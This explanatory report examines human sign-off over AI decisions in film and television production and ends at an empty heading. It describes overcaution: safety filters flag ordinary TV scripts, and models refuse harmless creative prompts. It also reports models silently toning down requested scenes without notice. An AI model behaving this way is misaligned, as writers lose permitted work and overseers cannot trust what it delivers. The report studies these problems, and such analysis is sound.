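# Human Sign-Off on AI Decisions About Scripts and Scenes

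## How scripts become scenes, and what sign-off means

Film and television companies use artificial intelligence (AI) software to assess scripts, draft dialogue, generate shots and alter scenes after a crew has filmed them. Some of this software only offers suggestions, while some makes choices that stand unless a person steps in. Human sign-off is a way to keep people in charge of such choices. A named person with the authority to reject a choice must approve it, on record, before it takes effect. Productions already depend on approvals of this sort. A producer approves the script, a studio approves the budget, and somebody approves the final edit. People in the industry disagree about which of the software's choices need the same treatment, since a single film involves far more small decisions than anyone could approve one by one.

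### From submission to release

A script usually reaches a production company through the writer's agent. The company gives it to a reader, who writes coverage, a summary of the story with an assessment of the premise, characters and dialogue. The company uses the coverage to decide whether the script goes further. The formal decision belongs to a producer or a development executive, but executives often read the coverage first and may never open the script if the assessment is unfavorable, so a reader can in effect reject a script.

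If the company takes on the script, the writer revises it through several drafts, and producers and executives give notes (comments and requests for changes) on each one. In American television, the head writer usually also runs the series and settles most questions about the scripts, subject to the studio and the network. Whoever is paying decides whether to make the film or series, a decision called the greenlight.

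The director of a television episode joins this process late. According to a summary of the 2023 contract by the Directors Guild of America, the US directors' union, the producer must hand over a working draft at least one day before the director starts to prepare. The contract also requires at least seven days of preparation for a one-hour network drama.

Before shooting starts, the production office numbers the scenes and locks the pages, so every department works from the same document. Later changes go out as replacement pages. If page 45 grows, the extra material becomes page 45A and nobody has to renumber the rest. An assistant director breaks the script down into lists of cast, props, costumes and locations, and uses them to build a shooting schedule, which rarely follows the order of the story. On set, the director chooses the shots and guides the performances, within the budget and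 schedule.

The editor then assembles the footage. Under the DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), the director must see this first version within six days of the end of shooting on a one-hour series. The director then has four days to prepare a director's cut without interference. The DGA's checklist gives directors of most feature films at least ten weeks. The director screens the result for the producer and for whoever holds final cutting authority, usually called final cut. That person is often a producer or studio executive, though some directors negotiate it for themselves.

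Once the holder of final cut is satisfied, the picture is locked, which means the order and length of the shots stop changing. Composers, sound editors and visual effects artists can then finish work that depends on exact timing. Actors also re-record lines that the microphones did not pick up well, which is called looping. In American directors' contracts, "dubbing" means mixing sound and music, while most viewers know it as replacing dialogue with another language. Under the standard agreement between Canada's directors' guild and its producers' association, DGC/CMPA (2026), a distributor can still re-edit a finished cinema film for television. It must notify the director at least six weeks before broadcast, and the director may comment, but the distributor makes the final decision.

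Later changes cost more because each stage builds on the one before. Suppose software proposes cutting the last scene of a nurse, a supporting character in a hospital drama. If the script is still in draft, the writer loses a few pages and perhaps an afternoon. Once the shoot is scheduled, the assistant director has to rework the schedule, and the production may still owe money to the actor and the location. After the shoot, the money spent filming the scene is lost, and if a later scene refers to the nurse's departure, the editor must find a way around the gap. After picture lock, the music, sound and effects also need adjusting, as does any foreign-language version already made.

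The DGA's *Basic Agreement of 2020* also set daily charges for late scripts. A series past its first year that had used up its allowance of late scripts owed $1,000 a day for the first three days a draft was late, and $2,250 a day after that. These sums are small compared with a television budget, but the rising rate reflects how much other work is waiting on the script.

Cutting a scene before filming costs almost nothing, but the crew never shoots it, so there is no footage to restore if the producer regrets the cut in the editing room.

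### Generative models and agents

The DGA describes generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content based on them. A text model learns from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow others in a given context. A writer types a prompt, such as a request for a farewell between a nurse and a patient. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the scene is complete. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce a different scene each time. For many video models, developers add random visual noise to existing clips and train the model to remove it. To make a new shot, the model starts from noise alone and removes it in steps, guided at each step by the prompt, until a moving image remains. Neither process guarantees that the result suits the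 story.

An agent is software that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps. A person sets a goal, and the program sends it to the model. The model produces an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Suppose an editor tells an agent to cut the hospital drama from 46 minutes to 42. The agent transcribes the episode, ranks the scenes by how much the plot depends on them, removes the nurse's last scene, smooths over the gap in the soundtrack and uploads the new version to the producer's review folder. The editor asked only for a shorter episode, and no one separately considered whether to remove the nurse's last scene.

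### What counts as sign-off

An automated decision is a choice about a script or scene that software makes and that takes effect unless someone reverses it. If the software lists the nurse's scene as a candidate for removal, but the scene stays in until an editor deletes it, the software has made a suggestion. If the software removes the scene itself and the episode goes ahead without it, that is an automated decision, even though the analysis behind it may be the same.

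The difference between an AI suggestion and an AI decision is less clear in practice than in theory. A tool that ranks 500 submitted scripts only suggests which to read. But if the executive reads only the top twenty, the other 480 are in effect rejected because of their rank.

Sign-off is recorded approval by a named person with the authority to refuse, given before a decision takes effect. For the nurse's scene, this could mean that the editing software holds the cut until the producer with final cutting authority accepts or rejects it, then logs her answer. The point where the software stops and waits is called an approval gate. An assistant who clicks "accept" to keep the export moving has not given sign-off, because the assistant had no authority to refuse. A producer who says "fine" in a corridor has not given it either, because nobody can later establish which version she meant.

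A signature alone does not prove sign-off either. The DGA's 2020 agreement required a production manager to sign a statement of the date the director received each episode's draft. That signature only recorded a fact, and the production manager could not stop anything by withholding it. Final cut comes much closer to sign-off. Under the same agreement, the director's deal memorandum (a short contract) had to name the individual who held final cut, and if that person left the company, a successor of equivalent rank had to take over. So the industry already has a way to assign a creative decision to a named person. But final cut does not require a separate decision on each scene, so a producer can approve a 42-minute episode without learning that a farewell was removed from it.

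"Human in the loop" is a looser term than "sign-off". *Human in the Loop* (Finney, 2025) uses it for the involvement of human judgment in developing, training and operating AI systems. In the narrower sense that matters for production tools, it means that a person must act before anyone can use the system's output. The assistant who clicks "accept" is a human in the loop, but sign-off requires more than that click.

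Four other arrangements are easy to confuse with sign-off, partly because film contracts use all of them and often in neighbouring clauses.

Disclosure is a duty to inform. Directors UK's *Creative Rights Minimum Terms for Feature Film* (2017) requires the employer to disclose who else holds approval over the script, the cast and the final cut. In the nurse example, the director would be told that software had removed the scene, which is useful to know but doesn't restore it.

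Consultation goes a step further by requiring the decision-maker to hear a person's view, but not to follow it. American and Canadian directors have broad consultation rights. Under DGC/CMPA, producers must consult the director before making any creative decision about a production and must consider the director's advice in good faith, but the producer's decision is final. Under DGA (2026), employers must also consult the director before using generative AI on the creative elements of a picture. So the producer of the hospital drama could call the director, hear a good argument for keeping the nurse's farewell, and still cut it without breaching her obligation.

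Consent is permission that the affected person may withhold. It is rarer in directors' contracts, and the clearest case concerns physical danger. Under the DGA's 2020 agreement, an employer could not add a stunt to the shooting script, or make one more difficult, without the director's consent, which the director could not unreasonably withhold. Consent and sign-off both allow someone to say no, but consent protects that person's own interests, while sign-off belongs to a person who answers for the work. The actor playing the nurse has an obvious interest in her last scene, but actors do not ordinarily have a right to remain in the edit, so cutting it would need sign-off, not her consent. If the software instead proposed to keep the scene and give her new lines using a copy of her voice, her consent would be a separate question, and the producer's approval could not replace it.

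Monitoring happens after the software has acted. A supervisor might read the software's log every Friday, notice that it cut the nurse's farewell, and restore it. This works well enough while the picture is unlocked and the footage is at hand, but badly if the episode went to the broadcaster on Thursday. Monitoring also depends on someone remembering to check, whereas an approval gate holds the cut until someone approves it.

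These arrangements can be combined. The producer might consult the director, sign off on the cut, and tell the actor before the episode airs. Problems arise when a company describes one arrangement as another, for example by promising "human approval" when an editor only receives a notification.

### How much film and television use AI

Most of the available figures come from Britain, and they measure the use of AI tools rather than the number of decisions software makes. In June 2025 the British Film Institute (BFI) and three universities published a review that found generative AI in use or on trial for tasks including subtitling, dubbing, visual effects and archive work.

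A year later, *AI Adoption Plan* (Davies, 2026) reported that 44% of British film, television, video and photography businesses had adopted AI, compared with 33% of businesses in all sectors. Davies is the official AI champion for the creative industries and favours adoption, but she reports that most firms begin with office automation, cost forecasting and similar work. In animation, she finds that many firms keep experimental AI output away from anything the client will see.

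Individual workers report lighter use. *AI skills in film and television production* (Lees and Byrne, 2026) surveyed British crew between January and May 2026. Of the respondents, 31% never used AI in their work, 34% used it rarely, 20% sometimes, 11% frequently and 3% always. When listing their tools, they named the chatbot ChatGPT 33 times and the video generator Runway three times. One assistant editor described AI as great for temporary sound and graphics because little in that department was final.

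That does not contradict Davies, since a company can count as a user even if only a few of its staff are. The survey also had only 131 responses and focused on crew, so it is much weaker evidence about the producers and executives who decide which scripts to buy.

Binns and Thomas (2026), film and media academics in Australia, make stronger claims in *Most mainstream films already use AI*. They argue that AI-assisted software handles script breakdown, scheduling and budget modelling for most studio features, that AI dubbing and subtitling are now standard, and that companies use algorithmic analysis to inform greenlight decisions. They offer no figures, so their account is better read as an informed description than as a measurement. It is compatible with the crew survey, because a camera assistant would have little reason to know how the studio built its budget. Wholly generated entertainment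 is a separate matter. Luminate's *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (2026) concluded in March that AI video had not meaningfully displaced films and shows.

Formal controls are less common than AI tools, at least among smaller companies and freelancers. In the survey by Lees and Byrne, 61% of respondents had never received ethical or professional guidance on AI from a union, professional organisation or regional skills body. Davies reports that larger organisations are more likely to have approval mechanisms and explicit risk categories. Small firms often have neither, and limit the risk by trying AI on back-office work first.

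## Decisions that software already makes about scripts and scenes

Software already ranks submitted scripts, declines to draft certain scenes, plans and films short animations without a crew, and changes films that audiences have already seen. These decisions differ in who sees them and whether anyone can still reverse them, and both differences affect where a production would need sign-off.

### Ranking and rejecting scripts

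Companies were selling software for judging film projects long before chatbots. Cinelytic, based in Los Angeles, forecasts a film's revenue from details such as its genre, budget and cast, and Warner Bros. agreed to use it in 2020. ScriptBook, a Belgian company, worked from the screenplay itself, analysing the characters and plot and forecasting the film's audience and earnings. Largo.ai, a Swiss company, also analyses scripts and suggests actors for the parts.

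Developers train this kind of forecasting software on past films, describing each film as a list of measurable features paired with what it earned. The model learns to predict earnings from those features, then does the same for a new project. An executive or investor sees the forecast, but the writer usually does not. The method should work best for scripts that resemble films in the data, because the model has few relevant examples for a script unlike anything studios have released. Scripts that were never filmed have no earnings, so the model can't learn from them.

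Most accuracy figures come from the companies that sell the software. In 2018 ScriptBook said that it had run its software on 62 films that Sony released between 2015 and 2017. Of these, 32 had lost money, and the software would have flagged 22 of the 32. That count is only meaningful alongside the number of profitable films the software would also have rejected, because software that rejected every script would have flagged all 32. A fair test also needs films that the developers did not use in training and, ideally, forecasts recorded before release. Outsiders can rarely run such a test, since clients buy the forecasts privately and have little reason to publish the wrong ones.

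Other models try to predict how viewers will respond to a scene. *Exploring the Creative Potential of AI in Filmmaking* (Pan, Benini and colleagues, 2025) describes models that estimate where in the frame people will look and what they will feel. According to the paper, these models are beginning to let filmmakers predict average responses without a test screening. The paper is a workshop proposal and does not test how well they work. An average would also be a poor guide for a film with a small, devoted audience, which might love a scene that most people dislike.

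Newer coverage tools use general language models. The user supplies a script and instructions on what to assess, and the model returns a summary, comments and often a score or a recommendation. Cinelytic now sells such a tool, called Callaia. The output looks like a human reader's coverage, but the assessment depends on the model's training and instructions. Unlike a revenue forecast, the score need not be based on any record of how similar scripts turned out.

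Researchers have found several recurring biases in language models used as judges. A model choosing between two texts may favour the one it reads first. Models also tend to give longer texts higher marks, and some favour text they generated themselves. A company that compares scripts in pairs could therefore get a different winner by swapping the order, and a script drafted with the model that the coverage tool uses could have an advantage over one that a person wrote.

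In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) describe a website they built to test AI models on interactive stories. Building it raised several of these problems. The site gives each model tasks such as writing dialogue, characters and plots, and a language model rates the results. Because there is no answer key for a convincing character, the researchers told their rater, Claude Sonnet 5, to judge as four different professionals, including a terse director and a senior narrative designer. When they tried two other models from the same developer, Opus 5 and Fable 5, both gave higher marks. A script near the cut-off could therefore pass or fail depending on which model a coverage company uses.

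The researchers also removed any trace of which model had written each text, but a model may still favour writing that is familiar to it. For music and video, where watermarks could reveal the maker, they used two raters and let neither rate work from its own model family. For text, a Claude model did all the rating, and Claude models took the first four places. Those models may have written the best stories, but this design cannot rule out that the rater preferred its own family.

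The software that checked historical facts made mistakes too. Early on it often missed claims about the wrong period, so Koenitz and colleagues gave it web search and more time to reason. Its scores then varied between runs, so they used the median of three. The software still marked down a correct passage about Malta's application to join the European Union because it confused events of 1996 and 1998. A human reviewer who knew the history noticed the mistake. In script coverage, the writer is the person most likely to notice such a mistake, but may never see the coverage.

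Sonnet 5's safety filter also caused it to refuse twice to rate a puzzle that another model had designed, and the researchers kept an older model's scores. A company that ranks scripts by score would need a rule for unscored scripts, because putting them at the bottom of the list would in effect let the safety filter reject them.

A company usually discovers a wrong acceptance, because the film gets made, loses money, and somebody asks who recommended it. A wrong rejection is harder to discover because there is no film, and so no box office to compare with the forecast. Suppose that 50 of 500 submitted scripts would make good films, and that executives read only the software's top twenty. If twelve of those are good, the company sees a 60% success rate, but it doesn't see the other 38 good scripts, 76% of the total, which the software ranked too low to be read. To estimate how many good scripts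 the software missed, somebody would have to read a random sample of the rejected ones, preferably without knowing their scores.

The company still has the file and can reverse a rejection at any time, but nobody has a reason to open it. Human readers also reject good scripts, but a writer can send a rejected script to another company, where a different reader may like it. If both companies use the same software, the second submission may only get the same result.

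### Refusing and softening scenes

Once a company has taken on a script, the writer may ask a language model to draft or revise scenes, and a safety filter may then block some of them. Developers train their models to decline certain requests. Many also run a separate program, called a classifier, on the user's prompt and the model's reply. It scores the text for categories such as violence, sexual content and self-harm, and flags it if any score passes a threshold. Depending on the product, a flag may produce a warning or hide the text. The developer sets the threshold, so a company that knows nothing about the script decides how much violence the scene can contain.

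The most detailed test on television scripts is now a few years old. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) collected synopses of 1,392 episodes, covering the first seasons of 100 popular shows in the United States. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a script from each synopsis, after replacing most of the names so that the models could not just recall the episode. They then ran these scripts and 81 real scripts from the same shows through OpenAI's moderation classifier. The classifier's results sometimes varied between runs, so they ran it 20 times on each generated script and 60 times on each real one.

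The classifier flagged 69% of the real scripts, 18.6% of those by GPT-3.5 and 17.2% of those by GPT-4. Many of the real scripts it flagged were ones the television industry considered suitable for teenagers. It flagged 71% of those rated TV-14, which warns against viewing by children under 14, even though OpenAI let people use its products from age 13. It also flagged half of those rated TV-PG, a milder category.

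The classifier flagged scripts mainly for violence. It flagged more than 45% of the scripts generated for superhero series such as *Luke Cage* and *Daredevil*. Animated comedies like *South Park* did badly because they scored high for harassment.

The gap between real and generated scripts may partly reflect their length. In a pilot test, the generated scripts averaged 576 words and the real ones 11,728, so a real script had about twenty times as much text that the classifier could flag. The 69% does not mean that a writer working scene by scene would be refused two times out of three. Mahomed and colleagues also expect a studio to use its own customised model, not the public one.

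Their results also suggest that a model can change a story without refusing to write it. The classifier flagged the longest synopses, which described episodes scene by scene, more often than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them. Mahomed and colleagues infer from this that GPT-4 may not have written the episode they asked for. It probably left out or toned down some of the material that the classifier would have flagged.

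GPT-4 openly refused in a few of its replies, but a softened scene comes with no notice. Suppose the writer of the hospital drama asks for a scene in which the nurse admits she has thought about suicide, and the model returns one in which she says she is exhausted. The writer may notice and object, but a producer who reads only the finished draft would not know the writer had asked for anything else.

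Several of the same researchers then tested five moderation services on film plots, episode synopses and other texts to see which stories the filters got wrong (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*). They counted any flag on an acceptable text as an error, and treated a plot as acceptable if the film or episode was rated PG-13, TV-14 or milder. On the longer texts, which included the plots and synopses, the error rate was about 3% for OpenAI's service, 6% for the open model Llama Guard and 8% for Anthropic's model. These rates are much lower than the 69% for real scripts, but a synopsis is much shorter than a script and usually milder.

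Proebsting and colleagues compared groups by dividing each filter's error rate on texts about a group by its error rate on all texts. A ratio of 1 means the filter makes errors on texts about that group at its usual rate. Anthropic's model wrongly flagged about 25% of the texts about men, roughly three times its overall rate, and OpenAI's service had a ratio of 5 for men. Violence was the most common theme in the errors of four of the five services, so the figures for men may partly reflect action stories. Several services also had high ratios for texts about non-Christian religions. The categories in which texts were flagged also differed by group. For example, the filters were more likely to flag texts about disability for self-harm, which could make a drama about a disabled character harder to draft than one about a character without a disability.

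In *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) asked writers what such filters are like to work with. They held three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion. They rated the models' support for creative work at an average of 54.6 out of 100, on an index where 50 counts as mediocre and 90 as excellent. All of them already used AI in their work, so comedians in general might have rated the models lower.

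Some of their complaints were about open refusals. One comedian wrote a monologue about Asian women, and the model answered with a statement about respect and inclusion. Another participant said the model had readily written a monologue from the perspective of a white man. A comedian who writes dark material said the model seemed to treat him as a suicide risk and stopped helping. Others described models softening their material, for example by removing the gay language from a show to make it more palatable. These are individual experiences, and nobody repeated the prompts to check how consistently the models behaved.

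Several comedians also objected to filtering during the first draft. Writers often produce tasteless or bad drafts and then edit them, and a filter at that stage can reject an idea before the writer has found out whether it works.

Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, but newer models still refuse some requests. In their 2026 benchmark, Koenitz and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 would not draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Fable 5 rejected four harmless prompts, even when the researchers tried again, because its filter classed them as dangerous cybersecurity content. Two of the four only asked for puzzles. In other cases a second attempt worked, or the researchers had to add that the content was fictional. Some models declined to make up details about a character's childhood fear of bananas until the researchers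 told them to act as narrative designers. The benchmark reports individual refusals, not how often a current filter would block a television scene, so it cannot show whether the 69% has changed.

Productions can use image generators for storyboards. *CuRe* (2025), a test of how well image generators depict different cultures, recorded what share of the requested pictures two older systems produced. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced 97.6% of the food pictures but only 33.5% of those in a category called "people". Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 98.8% of the pictures in the "people" category, so whether an artist gets a picture can depend on the choice of tool.

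Some researchers think a refusal could be useful to a writer. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) explored this idea by showing 22 creative writers refusals of innocuous requests, with different reasons and tones. An open refusal is also easy to get around, because the writer can rephrase the request, switch to another tool or write the scene herself. If the software softens a scene instead, she can restore it just as easily, but only if she notices the change.

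### Generating a film with a team of agents

In a fully automated system, no writer reads the draft before it becomes a scene. *FilmAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype that turns a short story idea into an animated film. The system uses GPT-4o, now an old model, to play a director, a screenwriter, actors and cinematographers.

The researchers first built 15 virtual locations, including a living room, a kitchen and an office. They marked 65 places where characters can sit or stand, set up 272 camera shots and selected 21 actions that characters can perform. They also wrote the 15 story ideas for the test, such as a quarrel that ends in a breakup. The software made the remaining choices, listed in the following table.

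| Stage | What goes in | What the software decides | What has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | The story idea | Each character's gender, occupation and personality | Director agent |
| Outline | The idea, the characters and the list of locations | Where each scene takes place, who is in it and what happens | Director agent |
| First draft | The outline | Dialogue, positions and actions | Screenwriter agent |
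| Revision | The draft, with comments from the director and actor agents | Which lines and actions to change | Director agent |
| Camera | The finished script and the available shots | The shot for each line | Director agent |
| Filming | The script with all its instructions | Nothing new: the software generates the speech and plays the scene | None needed |

No person approves any of this before the next stage begins, and some of the earliest choices are among the most important. For example, one story idea, about a late-night brainstorming session for a startup, did not specify whether the founders were men or women. The director agent had to decide, and everything that followed built on its decision.

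During revision, the director agent lists faults in the draft, the screenwriter agent rewrites it, and the director agent checks the new version. In one script, a character called Alex suggested meeting Emma at a café, but the next scene took place in his living room. The director agent pointed out the contradiction, and the screenwriter agent changed the line so that Alex invited her to his place. That fixed the continuity, but an invitation home means something different from an invitation to coffee. A human writer might have kept the café and moved the second scene.

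Actor agents also suggest changes. In one script, a woman called Dana had the line "Sounds rough." The agent playing her pointed out that her profile described her as empathetic and patient, and the line became "That must have been really tough for you." The new line fits the profile better, but it makes Dana sound more like a counsellor than a friend.

A draft can move forward without the director agent's approval. The revision loop stops when the agent approves the draft or after three rounds, the maximum the researchers set. The published procedure then passes on the latest draft, even if the agent still objects.

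Two cinematographer agents choose shots separately and debate the differences, and the director agent then decides. In a scene where Mia confronts Alex about messages to another woman, the first version used the same type of still shot for every line. One agent flagged that this might look dull, and the final version added moving shots and a close-up. A human director might have kept the camera still to make the argument uncomfortable to watch.

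The agents' checks improved the films. Human judges gave the plots 3.53 out of 5 when the agents worked as a team, compared with 1.87 when a single agent did all the jobs. Scores for the camera work rose from 2.07 to 3.53. The share of suitable actions rose from 80% to 88%, so in a sample of 50 about six were still unsuitable. The test was small, and the researchers had picked story ideas that suited their virtual sets. The same model wrote and criticised the drafts, so it may have missed some faults in both roles.

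Most of these choices would be easy to undo. The script records every line, position and shot as text, so a person could change one and run the scene again without calling back a cast or crew. But the system does not flag which choices deserve attention, and in the experiment people judged the results only after the agents had finished.

Software that generates a shot directly from a prompt keeps less of a record. Xu and colleagues gave scenes from FilmAgent to an early version of OpenAI's video generator Sora, which produced four characters for a scene that called for two. FilmAgent's script lists who is in each scene, so a reader could have caught the extra people before filming. With Sora, someone had to watch the clip and compare it with the prompt.

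### Changing finished films

*Raanjhanaa*, a 2013 Hindi romantic drama, ends with the death of its hero, Kundan. On 1 August 2025, the production company Eros International re-released the Tamil version, *Ambikapathy*, in cinemas with a new ending made with AI. In the new ending, Kundan wakes up in a hospital bed, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *Dhanush Criticises Altered 'Raanjhanaa' Climax* (2025).

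Aanand L Rai, who directed and co-produced the film, said that Eros had neither informed nor consulted him. He found out through an announcement on social media, according to India Today NE's *Raanjhanaa’s AI-edited ending causes uproar; director Aanand L Rai dissociates from re-release*. Dhanush, who plays Kundan, said that the company had gone ahead despite his clear objection. Eros disputed this in The Hollywood Reporter India's *'Raanjhanaa': Eros Says 'No Formal Objection' Was Communicated By Dhanush's Team*, saying that its representative had discussed the changes with Dhanush's team and received no formal objection.

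Both statements could be true, because Dhanush or his team may have objected in a conversation that Eros did not consider formal. A written record would have settled what he said, but it would not have given him the right to stop the release.

Bollywood Hungama's *Raanjhanaa AI-ending row* reported Eros's position that the new version was legally compliant and creatively supervised. Fernandes (2025), in *Eros Denies Aanand L Rai's Claims Over Raanjhanaa AI-Generated Ending*, quoted the company as calling the ending "a creative reimagining, not a replacement". So somebody at Eros evidently approved the change. An approval step in the editing software would not have helped Rai or Dhanush if the person approving the change worked for the company that wanted it.

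South First's *Anand L Rai upset over AI ending in Tamil version of ‘Raanjhanaa’* (2025) reported that Rai said all he could do was dissociate himself from the new version. He later called for a consent clause in film contracts, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *Aanand L Rai On AI-Altered Ending of 'Raanjhanaa'*. The original ending still exists, and Eros could go back to it. But Rai objected before the release, and it went ahead anyway.

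The company that objected to an AI edit of *Together*, a 2025 horror film, had more power. That September, the press reported that early screenings in China showed a gay couple in a wedding scene as a man and a woman. Someone had used AI to give one of the men a woman's face. Neon, the film's international distributor, said it had not approved the edit and demanded that the Chinese distributor, Hishow, stop showing that version. The general release planned for later that month did not go ahead.

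Somebody must have picked this scene and decided what to do with it, perhaps to satisfy Chinese censors, so the software probably didn't make the choice by itself. That person may have had authority over the Chinese release, but not Neon's permission to alter the film. The method also made the change harder to detect than a cut, which shortens the film and may leave a gap in the story. Replacing a face keeps the length and dialogue the same, so viewers may need to know the original to notice the change.

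In November 2025, Amazon began testing AI-made video recaps on Prime Video. The software picks out the main events of a season and combines clips with a generated voice-over, without changing the series itself. Its recap of the first season of *Fallout* placed flashbacks in the 1950s, although they take place in 2077. The mistake is understandable, because the series gives its future America a 1950s look. The recap also misdescribed the offer that one main character makes another at the end of the season. Viewers pointed out the errors, and Amazon withdrew the recap in December.

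The recap was wrong, and anyone who knew the series well could have corrected it before Amazon published it. Nobody in this case was asking for a right to refuse. If someone at Amazon watched the recap first, that person either did not know the story well enough or did not check it closely. Removing the recap was easy because it was only on Amazon's own service, but by then some viewers had probably used it to prepare for the second season.

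## Bias in generated scripts, and why reading one script does not reveal it

Anyone who knew *Fallout* could have spotted the errors in Amazon's recap. Bias in generated scripts is harder to spot because no single script needs to contain an error. If the chief surgeon in a hospital drama is a man, nobody will object, since many surgeons are men. But suppose a company generates 40 hospital dramas and 38 of them have a male chief surgeon. Nobody chose that pattern, and someone who read only one script could not have seen it. Finding it takes a portfolio audit, which means counting some feature across many scripts.

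### How bias gets in

The text used to train language models does not cover everyone equally. OpenAI has said little about the training text for its recent models, but it did list the sources for GPT-3 (2020). According to *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025), about 60% of GPT-3's training mix came from a large collection of web pages, 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, 16% from two sets of books and 3% from Wikipedia. The web collection contains a disproportionate number of English and American pages. Filters meant to remove pornography and hate speech from it also removed legitimate pages about same-sex marriage. Wikipedia has more articles about men than their careers would justify, and its articles about women contain more about their families. A model trained on this text can therefore be more biased than the world the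 text describes.

The way the software picks words can exaggerate the imbalance. Suppose the model has written "The doctor put down the chart and rubbed" and gives "his" a probability of 65% and "her" 35%. If the software picks at random according to these probabilities, 35% of the doctors will be women. If it always picks the likelier word, all of them will be men. A setting called temperature, usually written T, allows for anything in between. The probability of "his" becomes:

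0.65^(1/T) ÷ (0.65^(1/T) + 0.35^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, the probability that the model writes "his" for the doctor is 65%. It rises to 78% at 0.5 and 89% at 0.3. Once the model has written "his", it will usually keep the doctor a man and choose a name and manner to match. A company that lowers the temperature to get more predictable scripts may therefore also get fewer women doctors, even with the same model and prompt.

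Developers also tune their models after the main training. They typically show the model examples of good answers, then train it to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured what tuning does to fiction. The researchers used OLMo, an open model with a version available from each stage of training. They cut off human-written short stories partway through, had each version continue them, and compared the continuations with the original endings.

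One measure was how unevenly a story moves between topics. Human writers often stay with a subject for several sentences and then jump to another. On stories from *The New Yorker*, this unevenness was 8% below the human level before any tuning and 15% below it after training on example answers. It fell again in the later stages. Surprise and conflict also became rarer, and neutral sentences more common. The effect of the example answers is the least certain finding, because the tuned versions also received an instruction that the untuned one did not.

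Li and colleagues could not tell which training data caused the change. They cite Hamilton and Mimno (2026), who traced the recurring names, settings and professions in generated stories to data on raters' preferences rather than the original training text. If that is right, adding more varied books to the training text would not be enough.

Tuning may also cause bias in the other direction. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of gender in generated animal stories, describes an earlier audit in which ChatGPT put too many women in some male-dominated jobs, perhaps because of efforts to avoid bias. So a company can't assume it knows which way its tool is biased.

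How much this matters depends on the prompt. If a writer asks for a scene with "Dr. Amina Yusuf, 58, the daughter of a bus driver", the prompt specifies the doctor's sex, age and class, but asking for "a doctor" leaves those details open, along with race and nationality, and the model fills in whichever ones the scene needs. FilmAgent filled in such details for the founders of its startup. Writers tend to describe their leads in detail and leave minor characters open, so bias may be most common in small parts, such as the receptionist, the porter and the patient in the next bed.

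### Four kinds of fault

People use the word "bias" for several faults that call for different counts.

| Fault | Example from a hospital drama | What to count across scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped roles | The surgeons are men and the nurses are women | Each group's share of each job |
| Omission | No doctor, patient or visitor is Native American | Each group's share of all characters |
| Unequal agency or dialogue | Half the doctors are women, but men make the diagnoses | Lines spoken and decisions made, by group |
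| Homogenised plots | Every episode ends with a reconciliation at a bedside | How often the same events recur |

A script can avoid one of these faults and still have another. A tool that wrote half its doctors as women would pass a count of jobs by gender even if none of those women diagnosed a patient.

### Audits of generated stories

In January 2025 Rettberg and Wigers used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to generate 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt asked only for a 1,500-word "potential" story of a given nationality, such as Norwegian or Ghanaian. In the typical American story, a woman returns from the city to her small hometown, learns that the community is in trouble, organises an event that brings people together, and decides to stay. In one Ghanaian story, the young people have forgotten their traditions, so the main character organises a festival and teaches everyone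 the old dances. Norwegian heroines often met spirits in the forest, but most of them also organised their village.

The stories did contain local details, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for both Israel and Palestine. A reader who saw only the Ghanaian story might think the festival was one of these details. The reader would need to see the American and Norwegian stories too to notice that the model used much the same plot everywhere. Rettberg and Wigers found that after about ten stories from a country, the rest repeated the same content.

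The researchers read closely only the stories from a few countries and relied on samples and word counts for the rest. They had no matching set of human-written stories, and they point out that Hallmark's television films were formulaic long before AI. They deliberately used a bare prompt to see what the model does by default. A writer who develops a story with the model over many exchanges can get something more interesting.

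In *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues studied which characters get which roles. In 2023 they collected 500,000 very short stories from five models, including ChatGPT and Claude 2.0. The prompts described school, work and relationships in the United States and did not specify race or sex. Half of the prompts gave no character power over another. The rest paired a more powerful character with a less powerful one, such as a star student helping a struggling one. They inferred gender from pronouns and titles and estimated race from first names, mainly using Florida voter records in which people state their own race.

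In the stories without a power difference, 71% to 84% of the characters were White, depending on the model and the subject, compared with about 59% of the US population. Fewer than 3% of the stories about couples showed a couple other than a man and a woman. Women were slightly overrepresented, so an audit that counted only men and women would have missed these omissions.

When the prompt included a weaker character, minority names became much more common. The five models wrote 75,000 stories about a star student and a struggling one. They named the struggling student Maria in 13,580 stories (18%) and the star Maria in 364. John was the star 5,239 times and the struggling student 3,005 times. In a later summary, Shieh and colleagues add that Claude made Juan the struggling student 1,380 times and the star once.

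In one of these stories, John tutors Maria in Spanish, although she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her first language. A reader might find this odd, or might reason that many people speak a language better than they write it. Either way, the reader could not learn from that story alone that Maria was 37 times as likely to be the struggling student as the star.

The prompts may have contributed to this result. The published examples describe the star student as "American" but don't specify where the struggling student comes from, which could lead a model to treat the second student as foreign. But this wording cannot explain the shortage of minority characters in the other half of the stories, because those prompts also described the main characters as American. First names are also an imprecise guide to race. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the exact ratios are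 out of date.

Counting roles also misses differences in how characters behave. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) tested models on pairs of characters in social relationships. Most models used more emotional words for the women than for the men. They also tended to make the woman the protagonist, but one of the two language models used as judges rated the men as more psychologically complex. A producer who checked only how many stories had a female lead would have found nothing wrong. The finding about complexity is tentative because it depends on a language model's ratings.

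### Repeated plots

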